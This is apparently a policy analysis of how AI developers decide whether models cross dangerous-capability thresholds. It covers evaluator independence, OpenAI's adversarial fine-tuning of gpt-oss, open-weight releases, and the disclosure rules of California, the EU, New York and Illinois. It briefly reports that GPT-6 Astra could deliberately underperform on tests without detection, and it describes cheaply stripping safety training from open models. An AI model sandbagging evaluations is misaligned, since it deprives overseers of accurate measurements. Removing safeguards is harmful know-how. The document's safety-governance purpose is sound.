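An outside review would help most when a finding is uncertain and depends on a few experts, as was the case with Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. It can now ask for an outside review before a release, but its policy does not require one.

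### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they are evaluating and do not depend on it financially or operationally. For required reviews, its policy also excludes individual reviewers if they or their superiors have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's exclusions don't cover friendship or shared offices, so they are looser than the standard Gyges has in mind. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the task and notes that Anthropic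 can withdraw any authority it grants.

A rough calculation shows how much closeness matters. Suppose that the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 4, and that any reviewer endorses a correct safety finding 95% of the time. A tough reviewer endorses a wrong one 30% of the time, and a friendly reviewer 80% of the time. After an endorsement, the odds of danger are

- 1 to 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.30), or about 1 to 13, with the tough reviewer
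- 1 to 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80), or about 1 to 5, with the friendly one

The friendly reviewer's endorsement barely changes the odds of danger. But the reviewer objects to 20% of wrong findings and only 5% of correct ones, so an objection quadruples those odds, making them even. Readers who share Gyges' suspicion therefore have reason to heavily discount METR's agreement that the risk was low, but to take its doubts about the research threshold seriously.

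Gyges had charged that METR cannot act independently. METR published those doubts seven weeks later, which also weakens that charge. METR can publish a disagreement, but it still has no authority to make Anthropic change its finding or delay a release.

### The case for permanent evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, since bank supervisors answer to a government and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence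 have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

One argument for a permanent team of evaluators inside the company is that they could examine the evidence while staff were still deciding. Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. METR's reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the report, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

A model can be dangerous before its release, when employees and automated research systems are already using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. For a capability threshold, a developer needs both, since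 a new model may cross the threshold the week after a periodic assessment ends.

Permanent access also has drawbacks. Every evaluator is another person who could leak secrets or whose account an attacker could steal, and company staff have to spend time answering questions. Few people have the skills needed. Placing six evaluators in each of the four companies in METR's pilot would take 24 people, and checking Chinese developers or smaller American ones would take more. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is discussing an evaluator role with Hugging Face.

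In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor compares a claim with an accepted standard, but the study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies do not make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra also argues that the field cannot develop standards while it relies on judgements nobody else can examine. METR's November assessment supports this argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot propose a better one without seeing it. Private review may be the best available option for weapons data, but companies could publish many more of their numbers on research speed without revealing how they achieved them.

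Developers can object to outside review on the grounds that their own staff have usually worked with a model for months before an outsider sees it, and can tell a real weakness from a broken test. But METR found that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to read the evidence on acceleration. Their familiarity with the models also didn't prevent the faults METR identified in Anthropic's staff survey in May, and the company didn't notice for eleven months that filters were missing from its contractors' traffic. The objection is strongest against reviewers who see only a written report, as METR did in October, and is a good reason to give reviewers the access that employees have.

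## Determinations for models whose weights are released

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to work out what a capable adversary could turn the model into, because it cannot take the model back if it gets the answer wrong. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further without telling the developer. When Anthropic discovered that its filters were not running on its contractors' traffic, it could switch them on because it still controlled the model, but a developer cannot do this for copies of a model that other people run.

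### What changes when anyone can download the model

Removing a model's refusals takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on tiered access to AI, lists several demonstrations. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough. Researchers have also stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can shut down such a service.

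A developer can rate a hosted model High and still release it behind classifiers, monitoring and vetted access. Almost none of those safeguards work on a copy running on someone else's machine. In practice, rating an open-weight model High is a reason not to publish the weights, so a company that wants to publish has a strong incentive not to rate it High.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer also has to train a separate version to be as dangerous as it can make it, then test that version. This is called adversarial fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a necessary step before any open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what people could get out of the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM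 models.

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. This is a reasonable rough allowance for retraining if the developer has measured only the version it will release. If the developer has already tested a retrained version, lowering the threshold partly counts the same danger twice. The lack of monitoring after release is still a good reason to be stricter about releasing the model, but it does not change what the model can do.

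The impossibility of recalling a model also changes the decision rule used earlier. For a hosted model, the length of an extra assessment cancelled out, because the developer could add or remove safeguards at any time. It does not cancel here. Let *C* and *H* now be losses per year, *C* from withholding a harmless model and *H* from having released a dangerous one. Suppose a further study would take a time *t* and settle the question, and that a dangerous model would go on adding to the danger for a time *T*. Waiting for the study is better when

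*p* × *H* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *C* × *t*, that is, when *p* > (*C* × *t*) ÷ (*C* × *t* + *H* × *T*)

If *H* is fifty times *C*, the study takes three months and the danger lasts three years, the developer should wait whenever it thinks the probability of danger is above about 0.17%, compared with 2% for a hosted model. If somebody else would publish an equally capable model within six months, *T* shrinks to half a year and the cutoff rises to about 1%. Few studies settle the question completely, so these figures overstate the case for waiting, but a developer should still want stronger evidence for an open release than for a hosted one.

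### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried, before the release, to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which measures only the published version.

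The study assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on it. OpenAI's staff took the adversary's role, using the company's most effective training methods. They covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, because they judged the model far from the High threshold there and did not expect a little extra training to change that.

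The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on searching the web. Scores changed most on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' baseline of 20%. A developer that had tested only the released version could not have learned from that score how much the model knew.

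The retrained gpt-oss was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though staff had prepared training data to address that weakness. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and lower on every other internal biology test. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

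Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with the leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest, usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat R1 on protocols, and scored three to five points higher than R1 on SecureBio's tests. It had a clearer lead on troubleshooting questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online.

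Further training did much less for hacking. Staff used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but the model's gain on the hardest set, which they had kept out of the training, was within the margin of error, and its score stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, four of them easy, every model scored zero unless the testers gave hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches.

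The study left the final rating to OpenAI's wider procedure. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training.

### How well the evidence supports the finding

The finding that gpt-oss is below High is better supported in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that cannot get through an easy simulated network unaided, even after its developers have tried to make it good at hacking, lacks skills that High requires. The biology finding depends on gpt-oss being no better than o3 and o3 being below High, so it can be no more reliable than OpenAI's rating of o3.

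That rating left little margin. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though SecureBio had found it roughly as capable as o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold. OpenAI then released the weights of gpt-oss, which scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's questions. OpenAI can answer that its ratings are consistent with its own tests, which put gpt-oss below o3 and ChatGPT agent above it. But the release could not be reversed, so a wider gap would have been better.

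Assuming that an adversary has a million dollars or more to spend is cautious for a threshold about novices, and Wallace and colleagues note that some of their training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. A government could spend far more. As Tse and colleagues explain, the novice's own budget is the wrong measure, because a professional team can retrain a model and publish it for anyone to use. The team need not mean any harm. The OpenAI study acknowledges that training a model for ordinary science or security work could also make it more dangerous. Size offers some protection, because the largest open models need substantial computing power just to run.

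The staff gave gpt-oss simple tools, and they concede that more elaborate software or help from other models might have raised its scores. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. Attempts also get cheaper and supporting software improves after a release. The developer of a hosted model can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but a developer that finds its open model has become dangerous can do little beyond warning people.

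OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering, citing studies in which models that never saw dangerous material resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched afterwards. OpenAI's filtering may have been too light. Even thorough filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that an attacker supplies, and OpenAI did not test what would happen if an adversary pretrained the model further on the missing documents.

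### The argument that a release adds little

Wallace and colleagues relied more on comparison with other open models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. If people can already download a model that is almost as capable, withholding a new one offers little protection. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not significantly advance the frontier.

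This marginal-risk argument is strong. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act as capabilities grew. The comparison was also conservative in one respect, because OpenAI's staff retrained only their own model and so probably underestimated what the other models could do.

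Every developer can argue that its model adds little to what existing open models can do. Suppose that open models start 20 points below a dangerous score on some test and that each new release improves on the last by four points, about the size of gpt-oss's lead over R1 on SecureBio's tests. The fifth release reaches the dangerous score, yet each of the five developers can truthfully report that its model added only four points, without having to justify the other sixteen. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach High or even Critical without any one large step.

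Tse and colleagues accept that small increases compound, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend. But they also propose basing the scrutiny of an open model on how far it is from the best closed models, with lighter measures for one well below them. That baseline also moves as closed models improve. GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so an open model could be well below the frontier and still reach the High level.

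Models with equal scores can also pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues counted only test results, and they acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. A small model that matches a large one makes the same ability available to people with less computing power, so releasing it can add a lot of risk without raising the best score.

In the decision rule, an existing open model lowers *H*, the extra harm from one more release, but not *p*, the probability that the new model has reached the threshold. OpenAI keeps the two separate by measuring biological capability against a 2021 baseline, so the existence of R1 could not lower gpt-oss's rating. A developer can reasonably defend a release by arguing that it adds little harm beyond what existing models allow, provided it reports the capability rating separately and shows how far the shared baseline of existing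 open models has risen.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open models have since become much better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts them six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability as of 16 October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on Epoch's index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

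Counting back from Epoch's estimate gives March or April 2026, when OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Counting from GLM-5.3's release gives a somewhat earlier date, and a matching index score does not amount to a capability rating. Even so, the best open model was probably close to a level of ability that OpenAI would release only with High safeguards. If the lag holds at four to seven months, an open model could match Astra's hacking scores between January and April 2027.

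Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so this doesn't demonstrate that the model can find unknown flaws, as Critical requires. But $1,000 is a very small fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its adversary.

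Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, tried to reduce a model's hacking ability before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 23 October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The removal therefore eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 points that K3.1 Pro would have gained over K3, or about a sixth.

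Moonshot's 90.5% figure is probably the more informative one for a capability determination. It shows what the model could do when its training included the missing material, and an adversary could try to put similar material back. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which is the part an outsider can most easily add to. Retraining would still be expensive, since AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores, because reporting only the lower one would have made its model look safer.

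Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework commits the company not to deploy a model without appropriate safeguards if it exceeds a risk threshold for weapons, offensive hacking or automated AI research. Since nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that reliably survive retraining, releasing Ergo under that policy amounts to a judgement that it is below all three thresholds.

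Amazon (2026) emphasizes coding, science and office work results in its launch announcement, but these results are still relevant to hacking. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55.3%. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity. A model that codes well is not necessarily good at hacking, but the failures of gpt-oss came mostly from poor planning and tool use, and Ergo's coding scores reflect those skills.

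The most informative evidence would therefore be how well a retrained Ergo performs on hacking and weapons tasks. Customers will retrain it. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, at the launch, Amazon's Peter DeSantis urged customers to download the model and "post-train it", and said that they wanted a competitive alternative to open models from China.

### What Chinese developers disclose

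None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company, although Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 partly fills this gap. It adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model can be green only if its risk is acceptable even after someone has maliciously retrained it.

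That is a stricter test than many Western companies have written down for open models, but the framework gives no scores that would place a model in a zone. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables and how well society could cope with the harm. Under this approach, the same model could cross the threshold in a poorly prepared society but not in a well-prepared one. A developer can't control where people download its weights, so it would have to judge the model by the least prepared society.

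Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start and the developer time to find problems. That protection ends once the weights are out, and Epoch's Firefox attacks show what the model can still do.

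Moonshot and Z.ai have mainly disclosed test scores, release procedures and general principles. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is easier for outsiders to assess because it retrains the model as an adversary might and compares the result with a named threshold.

Outsiders can partly make up for missing findings, because they need nobody's permission to test an open model. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI and Epoch AI also measured the lag without the negotiated access that METR needed at Anthropic. But unless the developer gives them early access, outsiders can test a model only after its weights are published, too late for a finding of danger to stop the release.

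## What the law requires developers to record and publish

Most of the findings described so far became public because a company chose to publish them. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish some of this information, and the EU, New York and Illinois have adopted comparable rules. All four let developers write their own thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. The laws differ in how much of that decision a government or the public can see.

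### Who and what SB 53 covers

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties about dangerous capabilities apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with less revenue could release a model as capable as Astra without publishing a risk assessment.

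These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

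This bar is much lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But SB 53's list of dangers is shorter than the companies' own. It doesn't mention automated AI research or manipulation, and it seems to exclude a hacker who closely directs a model. So SB 53 may not require a company to report a finding like the one METR disputed at Anthropic, on whether AI had doubled the pace of AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says California will still need to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research.

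The definition also excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but not information available only from a rival's model. This makes the exclusion stricter than the marginal-risk argument OpenAI used for gpt-oss, which rested partly on what other open models could already do.

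### What the published framework has to say about thresholds

A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including security for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally. It must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers.

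SB 53 does not require a threshold for any particular danger, a number, or a test. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored at a median of 18% would probably have met this part of the law. An earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the bill's versions. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

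Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If the law had been in force, the company could have published its reasons as late as 13 June, three weeks after the release. The law sets no standard for the justification, so Anthropic's one-line explanation of its new CB-2 wording, that it would better track the threat model, might be enough.

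### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
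- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

The statute does not explicitly require the developer to disclose its determination, but "results" most naturally includes whether the model reached a threshold, and a summary that left this out would be hard to defend if the framework depends on it. The developer need not give scores, the effort spent on elicitation, the size of a trial, or its own confidence. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" would presumably have complied without that qualification. The developer must report only the *extent* of outside involvement, so it can name an evaluator without publishing the evaluator's conclusions.

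Because the duty attaches to assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, a framework that promises fewer assessments produces a thinner report.

The law also does not require a new report when a developer changes its conclusion about a model it has not modified. For example, better prompting might show six months after release that a model had been above a threshold all along. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the developer some reason to correct the record. However, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would usually cover a finding that was sound when the developer published it.

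### Summaries of internal use

Developers must publish the public report when they release a model, but staff may use the model for months before that. For this period, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

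The public does not see these assessments. They are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office's annual public report, first due in January 2027, covers only safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but a late amendment removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Confidentiality has an advantage, since a company can be franker with an agency than with its competitors. The quarterly schedule is harder to defend, because a developer can release a model well before its next summary is due. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it released the model 27 days later. A developer on a quarterly schedule that had filed its last summary on 6 August would not have owed another until early November, two months after the release.

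The law requires faster reporting of "critical safety incidents". Developers must report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. An incident must involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so crossing a capability threshold does not count by itself.

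### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Keeping the redacted information may matter more than describing it, because an investigator could later compare the two versions. But the redaction rule applies only to text that a document would otherwise have contained, and SB 53 requires summaries. A company that leaves a number out of a summary hasn't redacted anything. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows why this matters, because the public version was vaguer than the private one about how far AI had sped up research. Even if SB 53 covered that finding, it is unclear whether the vaguer wording would count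 as a redaction that the company had to explain.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the Code of Practice to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

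The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that matters for capability findings. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, lists four risks that signatories always have to manage: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, the last of which SB 53 does not include.

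**Risk tiers.** A signatory must set its tiers in advance and justify them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. The signatory must also describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, giving its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. No American state requires such a forecast, though one would warn regulators much as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds warn its own staff.

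Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory to the Code identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The capability determination is therefore one part of a broader judgement, much as it is at OpenAI, and a model in a high tier can still pass if its safeguards are good enough. The Code asks signatories to leave a safety margin for, among other things, weak elicitation and improvements made after testing. It also expects state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to call its model safe, which none of the American laws does.

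**The Model Report.** The signatory sets out this reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, the report is due before the model goes on the market and covers how the signatory identified and analysed the risks. The signatory must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

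Unlike a transparency report in California, a Model Report must change when the developer's finding changes. A signatory must update it if there are reasonable grounds to think the case for release no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that the company repeats the full risk assessment before it updates the report. If a later test showed that a model had been above a tier all along, the AI Office should learn of it.

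The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU law requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential.

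The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and other information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The EU therefore has a public authority that can test whether a company's finding is right. None of the three states has expressly given its regulator that power.

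The AI Office also needs staff able to use these powers. When the Code came out in July 2025, its drafters recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and described the existing team as excellent but small. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, which include Claude Opus 4.

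### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to California's. No developer has to publish anything under them until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

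The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's SB 53 almost word for word in its definitions, the contents of the transparency report and the grounds for redaction. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California asks only how the developer approaches them. The change could matter if a regulator insists on it. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that must agree before a developer can replace the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries with another.

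The office can also write rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly require developers to state plainly which thresholds a model has reached and provide the supporting evidence. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years to operate in the state, but it covers the company's owners and contacts, not its models' capabilities.

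Other bills in the New York State Senate would go further. One would require an outside reviewer to assess each year whether a developer had followed its framework, where the framework needed to be clearer, and whether the developer's redactions were lawful. Another, from Senator Gounardes, would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), copies most of SB 53 and adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the US. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give an audit industry time to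 grow, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

In Illinois, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The start date for transparency reports is less clear because the subsection doesn't give one. It could be read as applying when the act takes effect in January 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets it as starting in 2028, which makes more practical sense because the reports summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until then.

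The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer can insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no notes. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

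Anthropic's own yearly procedural review has little to do with whether a finding is correct, but the Illinois audit could go further. The auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the act, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who saw both versions of a report could arguably ask whether the public version misled its readers. It is not yet clear whether auditors will read their job that broadly. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and the researchers who have it may lack auditing experience.

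Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, a small but useful change because outsiders currently have to compare results across system cards by hand.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Is the determination disclosed? | To whom, and when | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not by name; the results of risk assessments should show it | The public, by release; the Office of Emergency Services, roughly every three months for internal use | Summaries of assessments, results and outside involvement |
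| EU Code of Practice | Enforcement powers since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Yes, as the model's position against risk tiers and the decision that the risk is acceptable | The AI Office, normally by release and again when the case changes; the public, in summary | Full reasoning for the AI Office; high-level results for the public |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | The public, by release; an office in the Department of Financial Services, roughly every three months for internal use | As in California, though the office can ask for more |
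| Illinois | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | The public, by release; the emergency management agency, roughly every three months for internal use; an auditor, yearly | Machine-readable summaries; unredacted documents for the auditor |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to begin because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. The history of these frameworks partly supports this. If a legislature had written Anthropic's 2025 threshold for entry-level AI research into law, it would have been enforcing a standard the company had abandoned by the following February. That example counts against fixing thresholds in law, but much less against requiring developers to disclose how they applied whatever thresholds they chose, because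 requirements to state sample sizes or confidence wouldn't go out of date in the same way.

### OpenAI's documents on Astra and the SB 53 list

OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra go well beyond what SB 53 requires for a release, which a few paragraphs could have covered. They describe the assessments, from the browser benchmark to the expert-led attacks, and report that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. They also cover the tests by Irregular and AISI and the other steps OpenAI took, including monitoring and the restricted Daybreak Blue access.

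The law did not require OpenAI to say anything publicly on 7 August, when Astra was still in development. At most, the finding would have gone into a confidential summary for the state. OpenAI also published results that weakened its case, such as Astra's ability to deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. A less forthcoming company might have reduced these results to a sentence.

SB 53 does little to improve disclosure of this quality, but it sets a minimum for companies that publish less. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gave no test results to compare with a threshold. A large developer that released such a model today would have to summarise its results. Legislators acknowledge in the statute's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but add that not all of them reported enough.

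SB 53 also sets a deadline for publication, so the timing is no longer up to the developer. More than three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon launched, Google DeepMind's list of model cards did not include it. This does not establish a breach, because Google could have published the information elsewhere.

SB 53 also doesn't require OpenAI to fill the main gaps in its account, which gives no dates for the tests, no count of failed attacks and no pass mark for the Critical safeguards. OpenAI can keep its internal Capabilities Report private, along with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any disagreement within the group. The AI Office could demand those documents from OpenAI, but it would have to keep them confidential.

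## When a developer's own rating triggers a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Since 2026, a company that rates a model High and then skips a promised safeguard may be breaking the law as well as its own commitment. Under SB 53, the developer itself determines whether a model has reached the threshold that makes the safeguards compulsory.

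### How the duty works

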